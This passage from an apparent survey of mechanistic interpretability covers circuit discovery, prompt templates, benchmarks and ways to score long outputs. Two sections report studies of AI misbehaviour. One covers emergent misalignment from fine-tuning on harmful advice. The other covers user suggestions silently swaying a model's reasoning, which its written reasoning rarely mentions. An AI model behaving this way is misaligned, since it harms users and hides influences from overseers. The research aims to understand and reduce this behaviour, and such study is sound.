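To test an abstract circuit on real prompts, the researcher has to translate it back into real edges. If the circuit includes the abstract edge from the subject to the end century, one real edge works normally in the war sentence and two do in the Black Plague sentence. The same abstract circuit can therefore have different sizes in different prompts, and Haklay and colleagues report the average size.

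Schemas don't eliminate the problems of summing scores. If an edge scores +5 from "Black" and −5 from "Plague", the scores still cancel because both words are in the same span. Narrower spans reduce this risk but are harder to match across varied prompts. Schemas also solve the matching problem only across different examples in the dataset. PEAP computes scores on real tokens before combining them into spans, so the clean and corrupted prompts in each pair must still match token by token.

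### Schemas written by language models

Writing a schema by hand requires knowledge of both the task and the model. Haklay and colleagues automated the process with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had it write a schema for each of three groups of five prompts, then merge the three schemas into one. If Claude could not apply the merged schema to at least 80% of the 15 prompts, they started again. Otherwise, Claude divided every prompt in the dataset into the schema's spans.

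In a second version, they used gradients to estimate which tokens most influenced the studied model's output, and marked those tokens. They told Claude to give a token its own span if it was important in many prompts. The schema then depends on what the studied model responds to, as well as on grammar and meaning.

Haklay and colleagues tested both versions on three tasks. For the greater-than task they used only GPT-2 Small, because Llama-3-8B got every prompt wrong. Llama's tokenizer splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, so the model didn't continue the template's "17" with two more digits. A template that works for one model can therefore fail on another.

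The third task was Winobias, a test of gender bias. Its prompts include sentences like "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", followed by a request to say who "she" is. The right answer is the doctor, but on such prompts Llama-3-8B gave the stereotypical answer 64.8% of the time. The team studied only the prompts where it made this mistake. They replaced activations with averages because there were several reasonable ways to construct a corrupted prompt, and each would have revealed a different part of the circuit.

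They checked the schemas in two ways. A division of a prompt is valid if it uses all the spans in the right order and assigns each token to exactly one of them. Correctness is the share of spans that match a person's application of the same schema. The results for the runs in the main experiments were:

| Task | Model studied | Valid | Correct | Valid, with mask | Correct, with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
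| Greater-than | GPT-2 Small | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| IOI, indirect object first | GPT-2 Small | 92.4% | 88.3% | 98.7% | 86.8% |
| IOI, subject first | GPT-2 Small | 98.0% | 91.7% | 93.7% | 88.5% |
| IOI, indirect object first | Llama-3-8B | 99.9% | 96.0% | 96.1% | 96.3% |
| IOI, subject first | Llama-3-8B | 95.1% | 81.5% | 98.2% | 92.3% |
| Winobias, right answer first | Llama-3-8B | 98.5% | 89.0% | 96.5% | 98.6% |
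| Winobias, right answer second | Llama-3-8B | 99.9% | 97.9% | 98.2% | 95.4% |

These figures overstate how well the process usually works, because the team ran it three times for each task and selected runs with high validity. Of the 42 runs, 14 fell below the team's target of 90% valid prompts, and the worst reached 48.1%. Two other models from 2024, Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, did not meet the target, though this is weak evidence about current models.

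To test whether the schemas lead to good circuits, Haklay and colleagues measured how often a circuit's top token matched the full model's. Position-aware circuits reached high agreement at much smaller sizes than circuits that ignored positions, whether a human or Claude wrote the schema. With the mask, Claude's schemas generally did about as well as human ones. They did slightly better on IOI in Llama-3-8B in the main experiment, perhaps because the human schema was based on research into GPT-2 Small. On Winobias, the human schema tended to reach the same agreement with fewer edges.

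Without the mask, the results were less reliable. On the greater-than task, Claude put all four digits of the start year into one span, while the human schema and the masked version separated the century from the last two digits. The circuits from the four-digit span were less faithful at small sizes. The last two digits determine the answer, so it makes sense that they need their own span.

All three datasets are built from templates, with one for the greater-than task, 15 for IOI and 33 for Winobias. Schemas can handle small differences in length and wording, but these experiments don't show that a language model could find a useful schema for prompts that people wrote independently.

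### Prompts in a different order

A schema also requires the spans to appear in the same order in every prompt. Even IOI breaks this rule. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the indirect object comes before the subject, and in "When John and Mary" it comes after. Attention only moves information forwards, so an edge from "Mary" to the first "John" can exist in the first prompt but not in the second. Haklay and colleagues had to split IOI into two datasets and find a circuit for each. Putting both names in one span would have avoided the split, but it would have mixed the signals from the two people the model has to tell apart.

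Real prompts vary much more. One user gives an instruction and then pastes in a document, another does the reverse, and a third puts half the instruction at each end. A schema can leave a span empty if a prompt lacks that part, but it can't reorder the spans. Researchers could group prompts by structure, but each group would then be close to a template. Haklay and colleagues left the problem to future work.

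Later studies have applied position-aware methods to more natural text without solving the problem of matching token positions. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used PEAP to study how five models rate text from 1 to 5, including Yelp reviews and answers to users' requests. In 21 of the 25 model-task combinations, restoring 200 edges or fewer recovered nearly all of the difference in rating between the clean and corrupted prompts.

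The texts are real, but each sits in a fixed frame, such as a review followed by a question about how positive it is and the word "Rating". The clean and corrupted prompts contain different texts with the same number of tokens, so the frames align, but the tenth token of the text might be "waiter" in one review and "the" in the other. PEAP can still run, but its scores for positions inside the review are hard to interpret. Feldhus and colleagues dropped positions when comparing circuits from different tasks. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), which traces how a Pythia model carries information about whether a subject is singular or plural, also reports scores by position in a template.

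*HyperDAS* (2025) matches token positions within a pair more flexibly, since they can differ between the two texts. A researcher describes a concept in words, such as the country a city is in, and a second neural network selects the positions in each text where the studied model represents it. However, the method locates one concept in one layer and doesn't build a circuit. Makelov and colleagues' illusion is also a concern, because a trained search can find a patch that changes the output without finding what the model normally uses.

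Another option is to do without positions entirely. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rank components using gradients with respect to the model's weights instead of its activations. The same weights operate at every position, so prompts of any length or order give gradients with the same dimensions. They average each example's gradients over several paraphrases, then look for directions that the averages share. An attention head or MLP weight matrix ranks highly if the gradients in its part of the layer are consistent across examples and it accounts for a large share of the common directions.

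On 12 tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, this method did about as well as EAP and its variants, or better, without using corrupted prompts to find the components. All the heads in its top ten for IOI in GPT-2 Small were in Wang and colleagues' circuit. But the method produces a list of components without edges or positions, so it can identify an S-inhibition head as important but can't show that the head carries information from the second "John" to the end of the sentence. To test the rankings, Zhang and colleagues replaced clean activations with corrupted ones, so they still needed contrasting prompts.

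## Measuring behaviour longer than one token

A patching experiment also needs a measure of how much the output changed. Most of the studies above based this measure on the model's prediction of a single token, such as a name or an end year. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) also used a next-token score to study how a language model adds two numbers.

### Why experiments score one token

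Computing the logit difference takes only one forward pass, which gives the logits for the whole vocabulary. The measure is continuous, so it captures the effect of a patch that raises the difference from −1 to −0.5, even though the wrong name still has the higher logit. It is also differentiable, so it provides the gradient that attribution patching needs.

Many behaviours of interest span more than one token. Advice can be harmful because of what it recommends in the third paragraph. A refusal may begin with "Sorry", but so may a helpful answer. Reasoning and tone develop over whole passages.

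Researchers sometimes measure a longer behaviour at the token where it starts. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) studies models that answer questions from retrieved documents and add citations. Its patching score is the logit of an opening square bracket minus the logit of a full stop, at a point where either could come next. The experiment uses only examples that share one structural template and whose clean and corrupted runs clearly favour opposite tokens. The score can show what makes the model begin a citation, but not whether the model then cites the right document.

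A one-token score can also overstate how much a model needs a particular component. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) examines how Gemma-4-26B, a model that processes images and text, chooses between two options. Patching identified a few attention heads with a large effect on the difference between the two answer logits. Setting the three strongest to zero reduced the model's direct answers to chance, but its accuracy returned to 100% when it reasoned in writing before answering, with those heads still set to zero.

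### Why longer outputs are harder to score

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If a patch changes the first word of an answer, the model computes all its later activations from different text. The fiftieth tokens of the original and new answers may belong to unrelated sentences, so the two answers no longer line up token by token. A researcher also can't easily separate the patch's direct effect on the fiftieth token from the effect of the 49 tokens before it.

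Another difficulty is that many answers can be equally good. "Don't take these tablets together" and "Those two medicines can interact" give much the same warning in different words. A patch could make one of these sentences more probable without making the model more cautious.

A human or a second language model can judge the meaning instead, but only after the patched model has written its whole response. The score then has no usable gradient, because choosing each token is a discrete step. Such judgments are also costly and give only coarse feedback on an intervention, according to Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues in *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*. Testing each of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges on one prompt with a 500-token response would take more than 16 million generation steps and 32,491 judgments.

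A cheaper option is to write the response in advance and measure how probable the model finds it. This technique is called teacher forcing. The researcher feeds the model the prompt and a fixed response a, then adds up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens:

score(a) = Σₜ log P(aₜ | prompt, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

If the model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the score is the log of their product, log 0.36, or about −1.02. Because a number may take several tokens, *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) uses the difference between two such scores to study how models read numbers from bar charts.

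*Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to refusal, sycophancy and writing in verse. It compared long responses that show the behaviour with long responses that don't, and selected the attention heads with the largest effect on the model's preference between them. Intervening on a small set of these heads controlled the behaviour better than intervening on heads chosen by correlation. The preference score is continuous and has a gradient, so it keeps most of the advantages of the logit difference. But the method still needs contrasting prompts, and the score covers only the responses the researchers supplied.

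### Checking a newly written answer

When a program can check the answer, the patched model can write freely. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with checkable requirements, such as avoiding commas or writing at least 300 words. It tested Qwen3 models, which can either reason in writing before answering or answer directly.

Switching between these modes changed the result on 10–20% of prompts. Thinking tended to help with "planning" constraints, such as word counts, which depend on the whole answer. It tended to hurt performance on "precision" constraints, such as avoiding commas, which a single slip violates.

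For the patching experiment, Senthil Kumar collected 215 cases in which a model met a constraint in one mode but not in the other, using models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters. Each patch copied one layer's attention output, MLP output or residual stream from the successful run into the failed one, at every prompt position the two runs shared. The model then wrote a new answer of up to 4,096 tokens, and IFEval's program checked whether it met the constraint.

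The average patch restored 32–58% of the failed precision cases and 14–40% of the failed planning cases, depending on model size. Senthil Kumar suggests that the model often has the information it needs to meet precision constraints once it has processed the prompt, while planning relies more on the written reasoning.

This interpretation has a serious problem. The two prompts are identical except that the version without thinking has an empty reasoning block at the end. Attention in these models moves information only forwards, so the extra tokens cannot affect the activations before them. The two runs should therefore have the same activations at the shared positions, apart from rounding errors, and the patch should do nothing.

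Two other results support this. In the 14-billion-parameter model, patching attention restored 43.5% of the precision cases, patching MLPs restored 43.4%, and patching the residual stream restored 44.4%. When at least one attention or MLP patch fixed a precision case, on average 78% of all the attention and MLP patches fixed it. Similar rates would be expected if the choice of patch made little difference. Tiny numerical differences may have changed an early token and, as a result, the rest of the answer. Some answers that narrowly failed the first time would then pass on the second attempt.

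A simple control would be to patch the failed run with its own activations and count how many cases still recover. Senthil Kumar reports neither this control nor one with random patches. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) uses a stricter test. It copies an activation from a prompt that states a constraint into two other prompts, one where the constraint applies and one without it. The patch counts as specific only if it shifts the log-probability gap between the right answer and a tempting shortcut by more than 1 in the first of these and by no more than 1 in the second. The researchers set this threshold in advance and ran a control with shuffled source prompts.

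The IFEval experiment did not require a one-token answer, but it still used paired prompts and strictly aligned positions. The two runs had identical activations at the positions that aligned, so swapping them could not change the output.

### Keeping the response fixed

*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield et al., 2026) studies how a user's opinion influences a model's written reasoning. Each prompt contains a real account of a moral conflict and the question of whether its author is in the wrong. A second version of each prompt adds a sentence in which the user suggests that the author is in the wrong.

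The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% in Gemma-4-E4B and from 72.3% to 62.5% in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Yet only 4 of 500 sampled responses from Gemma and 113 of 500 from DeepSeek explicitly mentioned it, so reading the models' reasoning would often not reveal the suggestion's influence.

To prevent the runs from diverging, Im and colleagues fed the model the same response after both versions of the prompt. At each token of the response, they compared the model's predictions for the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. A patch then gets the score:

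recovery = 1 − (average KL after the patch / average KL before the patch)

If a patch reduces the average divergence from 0.20 to 0.17, for example, it recovers 15% of the change in the model's predictions.

To find promising places to patch, they first trained a small network to edit the residual stream just after the middle layer so that the predictions under one prompt would match those under the other. In DeepSeek, this recovered 47.8% of the change, compared with 20.4% when they trained the network to reproduce the other prompt's activations instead. In Gemma, training it to reproduce activations could make the predictions worse than no edit at all.

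The most influential edits were mostly on words from the question and on "filler" tokens such as line breaks, indents and punctuation. Im and colleagues tested these positions by patching real activations from the other version of the prompt into the original model. Patching the filler tokens recovered 11.4% in Gemma, and patching the question recovered 11.3% in DeepSeek. Patching both recovered 16.2% in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. Patching the chosen positions recovered 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as patching the same number of random tokens, so the chosen positions seem to carry some of the suggestion's influence.

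The effects show up in the wording of the reasoning. In one example, a patch that removed the suggestion's influence made Gemma more likely to describe the author as feeling "guilt" after an apology and less likely to use the word "suspicious". A score based only on the final yes or no would not reflect this change in wording.

This method works with answers longer than one token and prompts of different lengths. The added sentence makes one prompt longer, but the question and the response after it are identical, so the researchers can match positions from there. They still need a pair of prompts, and every prompt places a different story in the same frame. Because the response is fixed, the experiment can show that a patch makes a different word more likely, but not what argument the model would have built from that word.

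### Measuring a direction inside the model

Researchers can also avoid comparing long texts by measuring a change inside the model before it generates any text. They can average the model's activations over examples with a behaviour, then subtract the average over examples without it to get a direction in activation space. They can then measure how far a patch moves the model's activations along this direction.

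*Tracing the Persona Circuit* used this approach to study how models play characters. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) adapted it in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of harmful material makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations.

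For each copy, they built a misalignment direction from 50 prompts that each had an aligned and a misaligned response. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in a response, so the two responses didn't need to match in length or wording. They then gave the original model and the trained copy the same prompt, and moved the output of one attention head at a time from the copy into the original. They scored each head by how much this changed the similarity to the misalignment direction in layer 23, at the last token of the prompt. Of 368 heads, three ranked in the top five for all three copies.

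To check that these heads affect what the models write, Haseeb and Tahir reversed the patch. As each trained copy generated its answers, they replaced the outputs of its top five heads with those from the original model. A second language model judged whether the answers were misaligned and coherent. As a control, the researchers repeated this with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
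|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent, and scores on a small mathematics test barely changed. This is good evidence that the heads contribute to the behaviour, especially in the financial and sports models. But the final test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. The response pairs all came from the medical model, so the direction may partly reflect their style or subject matter.

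The experiment used a pair of models instead of the usual pair of prompts, so the token positions matched automatically. It still needed a contrast between responses, and someone had to select the aligned and misaligned examples.

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also compared two models on the same prompt, but moved weights instead of activations. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training and then uses on every prompt. The researchers copied the weights of one attention head or one MLP neuron from an instruction-tuned Llama model into its base version, then measured how much closer this brought the base model to an "instruction direction" at one chosen layer and position.

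The purpose was to separate components that learned to follow an instruction from those that only pass the information on. On prompts that require an answer in capitals, activation patching mainly found attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching pointed to neurons in early layers. Disabling a few heads sharply reduced performance. Restoring those heads in the base model recovered little, but restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons help create the signal and the heads collect and route it.

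Similarity to a direction has a gradient, which makes it possible to estimate each component's effect without testing every one. For Llama-2-13B, the exact neuron tests took about 20 days of computing time, while the estimate took 28 seconds. The two methods' top 1,000 neurons overlapped by only 49%, though the overlap was 80% in a smaller model.

Weight patching doesn't require a corrupted prompt during the patch or a one-token answer. But Sun and colleagues still built the instruction direction by comparing paired prompts, with and without the instruction, at a designated position. They also needed behaviours with a strong enough direction, and only six types of IFEval instruction qualified, so the method may favour behaviours that the model represents in an unusually simple way.

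### What a small recovery means

Im and colleagues' recoveries of 11–19% have two plausible explanations. The suggestion's influence may be spread across so many positions that no small set carries most of it, or it may be more concentrated but the method fails to capture it. The comparison with random tokens shows that the chosen positions matter, but not which explanation is correct.

The trained editing network's results suggest that at least part of the shortfall comes from the patching method. In DeepSeek, the network recovered more than twice as much as patching the question and filler tokens did. It could edit every position, which fits the idea that the influence is spread out, but it could also create activations that neither prompt produces. An edit can change the output through a route the model doesn't normally use, as in the illusion Makelov and colleagues described. The network's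 47.8% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much ordinary patching could recover.

A first step would be to patch every position after the suggestion at the same layer. If this recovered 95%, the question and filler tokens would account for about a fifth of the effect that patching there can recover, and the rest would lie at other positions. If it recovered only 25%, these tokens would account for most of the recoverable effect, and their low figure would mainly reflect a limit of the method, since later layers can still attend to the suggestion's own tokens.

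Researchers could also add positions one by one. A steady rise in recovery would suggest many small contributions, while a sudden jump would suggest that several positions have to change together. Running the test with both noising and denoising would help identify backups, which can hide the importance of any single position.

The misalignment results show that changing a few components can have a large effect even on long responses. Replacing five heads removed about three-quarters of the misaligned answers in the financial and sports models. But comparing a trained copy with its original reveals only what the extra training changed, not the mechanisms both models already use to write an answer. A suggestion may influence a model's reasoning through many more of those shared mechanisms.

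The clearest test would be to train a model so that a user's suggestion affects its reasoning only through a few chosen components, then apply the same patching method. If the method recovered most of the effect in this model but only 15% in an ordinary one, distributed computation would better explain the low figure. If it recovered 15% in both, the problem would be the method.

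## How these requirements lead to templates

Researchers can work around most of the problems described so far, but each workaround has drawbacks. Templates are so common mainly because they avoid nearly all of these drawbacks.

### The argument for templates

The reasoning behind most templated experiments has five premises:

1. The experiment needs a contrast, usually a second prompt.
2. The two prompts must line up token by token.
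3. The answer must be short and easy to score.
4. Scores from single prompts are noisy, so researchers average over many similar prompts.
5. The model must usually answer correctly.

A template meets all five requirements with little effort. In IOI, changing a name creates the contrast, and the fixed frame keeps the positions aligned. The sentence stops just before a one-word answer. A program can produce thousands of variations, and researchers can choose frames that the model handles well.

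Natural prompts rarely meet all these conditions. Four of the five apply to individual prompts. If half of all natural prompts met each of the four, independently of the others, only about 6% would meet all four. Those prompts would be unusual and might still be too different from each other to average.

Some of these premises are stronger than others. A contrast is logically necessary, because a causal effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. But the alternative can come from zeros, noise or averages instead of a second prompt, and Haseeb and Tahir took theirs from a second model. Researchers prefer a second prompt because it supplies activations that the model actually produces.

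Some current methods, such as EAP and EAP-IG, need prompts of equal length so that their tokens can be aligned one by one. In general, though, a researcher only has to decide which activation replaces which, and this requires only positions with matching roles. Im and colleagues, for example, used prompts of different lengths and matched the text after the added sentence.

Every experiment needs some measure of the output. A one-token answer is mostly a convenience, because researchers can also score a fixed response or check a new one that the model generates.

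Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that a researcher can calculate a component's effect on a single pair of prompts exactly. But a claim about a behaviour in general concerns the average effect over all relevant prompts, which the researcher has to estimate from a sample. The exact scores that Méloux and colleagues calculated for IOI in GPT-2 Small varied greatly from prompt to prompt.

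Suppose an edge's score has a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts from one template. Averaging over 100 prompts gives a standard error of 0.1/√100 = 0.01. If the standard deviation were 0.4 on more varied prompts, the same precision would take 1,600 prompts. Using similar prompts therefore saves computation, but the result then applies only to prompts of that kind.

Templates don't remove all the noise. Méloux and colleagues resampled their datasets 100 times and found that the resulting circuits were unstable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports separate results for each template because different templates activate different circuits.

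The last premise, that the model must usually be right, is largely a convention. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how models close brackets, follows this convention by discarding prompts that the model gets wrong and generating more from the same template. But patching can also explain errors. Haklay and colleagues showed this by studying only the Winobias prompts that Llama got wrong.

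Patching does need a clear difference between the clean and corrupted runs. If their logit differences are only 0.05 apart, a patch that shifts that difference by 0.1 appears to restore 200% of the behaviour. Filtering for correct answers is a simple way to get this separation, but it excludes the failures that safety researchers often want to explain.

### Pressure from earlier work

Some reasons for using templates come from research practice rather than the method itself. The first is comparability, since it is easier to attribute a new result to a new method when the tasks stay the same. Méloux and colleagues followed Hanna and colleagues in using IOI, subject–verb agreement and the greater-than task, and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* uses the same three.

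Researchers also use known circuits to check their tools. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) reports that Wang and colleagues' circuit became a reference for evaluating automated circuit discovery. The circuit was also useful for the paper's own experiment, which tested whether the effect measured for one head still holds after an earlier head changes, because Wang and colleagues had already identified a suitable pair of heads.

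Kadu and colleagues changed an S-inhibition head and measured the effect of replacing a name mover's output. They controlled that output directly so that it could not respond to the change. In the median run, the name mover's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size. They repeated the test on 24 new prompts, with success criteria set in advance, and the results met both size criteria in all eight templates. To run this test on an unfamiliar behaviour, researchers would first have to find two connected heads.

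Benchmarks add to the pressure, because a method has to run on a benchmark's prompts to get a score.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares methods on two problems: finding circuits, and finding where a model represents a particular concept. Mueller and colleagues built it around four main tasks:

| Task | Example | Source of the prompts | Available contrasts |
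|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | An opening clause that names Nick and John, then "Nick offered a nail to" | 43 templates | Different names, or the same names in a different order |
| Arithmetic | "The sum of 27 and 64 is:" | Six templates | Different numbers |
| Colour questions | "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four options | One question format | A different object or colour, a different answer position, or different option labels |
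| AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) | "How does a tiger get stripes?", with four options | Existing school science questions in a fixed layout | A different answer position or different option labels |

They deliberately chose two extensively studied tasks, IOI and arithmetic, and two less-studied ones. They warn that repeated work on the same tasks can produce improvements that apply only to a narrow range of prompts.

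Each prompt comes with a fixed set of contrasting prompts, so differences between methods' scores can't be due to the choice of contrasting prompts.

The effect of this design is clearest in the multiple-choice questions. The colour questions all have the same form, so a program can replace "box" with "banana" or "brown" with "yellow". Mueller and colleagues explain that the science questions share no token-level template, so they left out contrasts that change the content and kept only those that change the format.

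The right answer to the tiger question is "from its parents". One contrast moves this answer from D to B, and another changes the labels from letters to numbers, but neither changes the biology. Patching is therefore likely to find components that track the position and label of the right option. Components that recall facts about inheritance may behave the same way in both runs, so patching would miss them. As a result, the benchmark's most realistic questions are more useful for studying how models handle multiple-choice formats than for studying how they use scientific knowledge.

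Even these contrasts don't guarantee alignment, because the reordered options may differ in length.

The need for correct answers also limits which models researchers can study. GPT-2 Small, one of the most studied models, is suitable for only one of the four tasks. It answered 92% of the IOI prompts correctly, but only 3% of the science questions and none of the additions. Contrasts can lower the accuracy of better models too. Replacing the usual option letters with random ones reduced Gemma-2 2B's accuracy on the easier science questions from 79% to 57%.

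### Two studies that ended up with constructed prompts

The same requirements affect studies with broader aims. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, by Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, examines the mechanisms language models use to solve logical reasoning problems. The prompts contain a few worked examples followed by a new problem, with facts such as "L is true" and rules such as "If L then N". The model writes out its reasoning step by step.

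At each step, the model has to choose a premise, decide whether it needs another one, and choose a rule. The researchers focused on these three decisions because models were least confident at the corresponding tokens. This reduced a long piece of reasoning to a series of short answers.

A program generated problems using random capital letters, altered each problem to create a corrupted version, and kept only pairs with identical structures. In one example, Rule 3 of the clean prompt is "If L then N". In the corrupted prompt, that rule is Rule 2, and Rule 3 is "If A then N". Once the model has selected L, it should apply Rule 3 in the clean prompt and Rule 2 in the corrupted one.

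The researchers supplied the reasoning for both prompts in advance, so the decision came at the same position in each. They scored the decision by the logit difference between "3" and "2" and averaged over many prompt pairs. They discarded pairs in which the corruption changed the logit difference by less than 0.5.

With this design, patching 30 of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct restored nearly all of the difference for selecting a premise or a rule, and most of it for deciding when to stop. Heads that read the facts and rules were in earlier layers, and their effects were more spread out.

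Nguyen and colleagues then tested the heads outside the original template and found similar results with two more natural wordings, although both kept the same sequence of steps. They also disabled about 3% of the heads while models solved problems from two established reasoning datasets, ProofWriter and ProntoQA. The accuracy of one model, phi-4, fell to 41.0% on ProofWriter and 35.0% on ProntoQA, both close to chance. Disabling random heads reduced accuracy much less.

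This is good evidence that the heads matter beyond the prompts used to find them. But the researchers disabled the heads by setting their outputs to zero, which can also disrupt other processing, so the result doesn't show that the heads make the same three decisions on the new problems. The new problems are also unlike most real prompts. The questions in ProntoQA, for instance, are about invented categories such as "tumpus" and "jompus". Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to reasoning in free-form text.

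The second study, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), trained copies of language models to predict the results of interpretability experiments on the originals. In one part, a copy learned to describe what a direction in activation space represents. This required no contrasting prompts, and the researchers could test it on activations from ordinary web text.

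Another part trained the copy to predict the outcome of activation patching, which required pairs of prompts. They created pairs such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of" from CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' dataset of simple factual statements. The copy received an activation from one prompt and had to predict whether inserting it into the other would change the answer, and if so, to what.

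A bare factual prompt still allows many next tokens, so a model might continue both sentences with "the". Li and colleagues therefore added the same instruction to both prompts, telling the model to answer only with France, Spain, UK, Italy, Egypt or "unknown".

The list made the answers easier to compare, but it also changed the task, because the model could now select a country from the prompt instead of recalling one. In 1,266 of the 1,318 filtered training examples for Llama-3.1-8B, patching the right answer's entry in the list at layers 8 to 15 changed the output. The exact rate means little because of the filtering, but the result suggests that the model often relied on the list.

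They also had to balance the data. Most patches left the answer unchanged, while patches at certain layers and positions always changed it. Without balancing, a copy could have scored well just by learning this pattern.

After training, Qwen3-8B predicted the exact outcome of patches to itself 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a trained Llama model and 5.0% for Qwen without training. But a version of Qwen trained without seeing the inserted activation still scored 59.9%. Much of Qwen's success must therefore have come from the text and the patch's location. These clues may be less useful on prompts with less regular wording.

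### Templates as experimental control

Researchers have good reason to accept these restrictions, because templates let them change one thing in a prompt and attribute the result to it. Biologists get similar control by growing cells in a dish, where they can set the temperature and nutrients. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that researchers learn most from patching when they control how the two prompts differ.

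Control also makes explanations easier to test. Wang and colleagues could predict that repeating the second name would cause errors, then test this by adding one sentence. In a collection of real conversations, those with repeated names would also differ in topic, length and style, and a researcher would struggle to separate the effects. Other groups can also regenerate the templated prompts and repeat the experiment.

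Templates are useful for rejecting weak methods, too. A method that can't find a simple mechanism under ideal conditions is unlikely to find a complicated one in ordinary text. MIB provides some evidence for this. Its circuit–model distance measures how far faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of many sizes, so lower scores are better. These are the results for Llama-3.1 8B:

| Method | IOI | ARC, easy | ARC, challenge |
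|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending the input vectors | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations inside the model | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of individual neurons | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Information flow routes | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Random circuits | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The two methods that did poorly on IOI also did poorly on the science questions. Ferrando and Voita's information flow routes did worse than random circuits on IOI but slightly better than random circuits on the easier science questions, where they were still far behind both versions of EAP-IG.

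The table also shows the limits of the defence. The two versions of EAP-IG are almost tied on IOI, but on the easier science questions one version's distance is nearly three times the other's. A researcher who tested only on IOI would have no reason to prefer either. Researchers can treat success on a template as a reason to test a method further, but they can't use it to predict how well the method will work elsewhere.

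Biologists who find an effect in a dish still have to test it in a living organism. The defence of templates depends on a similar step, in which researchers keep a circuit's components fixed and test them on prompts that the template didn't produce. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends tests on held-out families of prompts and counts transfer to new examples as part of strong evidence for a circuit.

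Researchers also need to specify which prompts their claim covers. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a claim about a circuit is a causal claim, and that researchers should define the exact quantity they are trying to measure. For example, testing whether certain heads choose the name in sentences from 15 templates requires a different test from testing whether they choose names in English text generally.

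The weakest test of a circuit uses new words in the same template, because the template itself may be what activates the circuit. Testing on new templates is stronger. MIB's hidden test set for IOI uses both new words and new templates, and Nguyen and colleagues went further by testing the attention heads they had identified on other datasets. But none of these studies tested its findings on a sample of prompts that users had sent to a deployed model.

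## Whether one task has one circuit

Most circuit discovery methods score each edge on every prompt in a dataset, average the scores, and keep the edges that rank highest. This produces a single circuit for the task and assumes that the model processes all the prompts the same way. Suppose half the prompts depend on edge A and the other half on edge B, and each edge scores 1 on the prompts that depend on it and 0 on the rest. Both edges average 0.5, so both can enter the circuit even though no prompt uses them together.

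If a model uses one circuit for a task, a few templates may be enough to find it. If it switches circuits when the wording changes, a result from one template may not apply to another. Work from 2024 by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, cited by Makou and colleagues, gave researchers reason to doubt that one task has one circuit. It found that the IOI circuit can fail systematically on harmless inputs.

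### What "the same circuit" can mean

When researchers say that two sets of prompts use the same circuit, they may mean any of the following:

- **Same edges.** Discovery selects largely the same edges for both sets. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 score 50/150 = 0.33.
- **Mutual transfer.** Each circuit is faithful on the other set's prompts.
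- **Same computation.** The model follows the same steps on both sets, such as finding the repeated name and ruling it out.

A model may have several routes that carry the same information, so circuit discovery can select different edges for the same computation. The same edges can also carry different information on different prompts. A circuit can transfer to other prompts just because it is large enough to contain the circuit for those prompts.

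A transfer test measures a circuit's faithfulness on prompts of a kind it was not found on. The natural comparison is with a circuit found on those prompts:

shortfall(i → j) = f(Cⱼ, j) − f(Cᵢ, j)

Here f(Cᵢ, j) is the faithfulness of the circuit found on prompts of kind i when it is tested on prompts of kind j. If the circuit found on kind j scores 0.9 on prompts of that kind and the circuit found on kind i scores 0.6 on them, the shortfall is 0.3.

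### One circuit for two tasks

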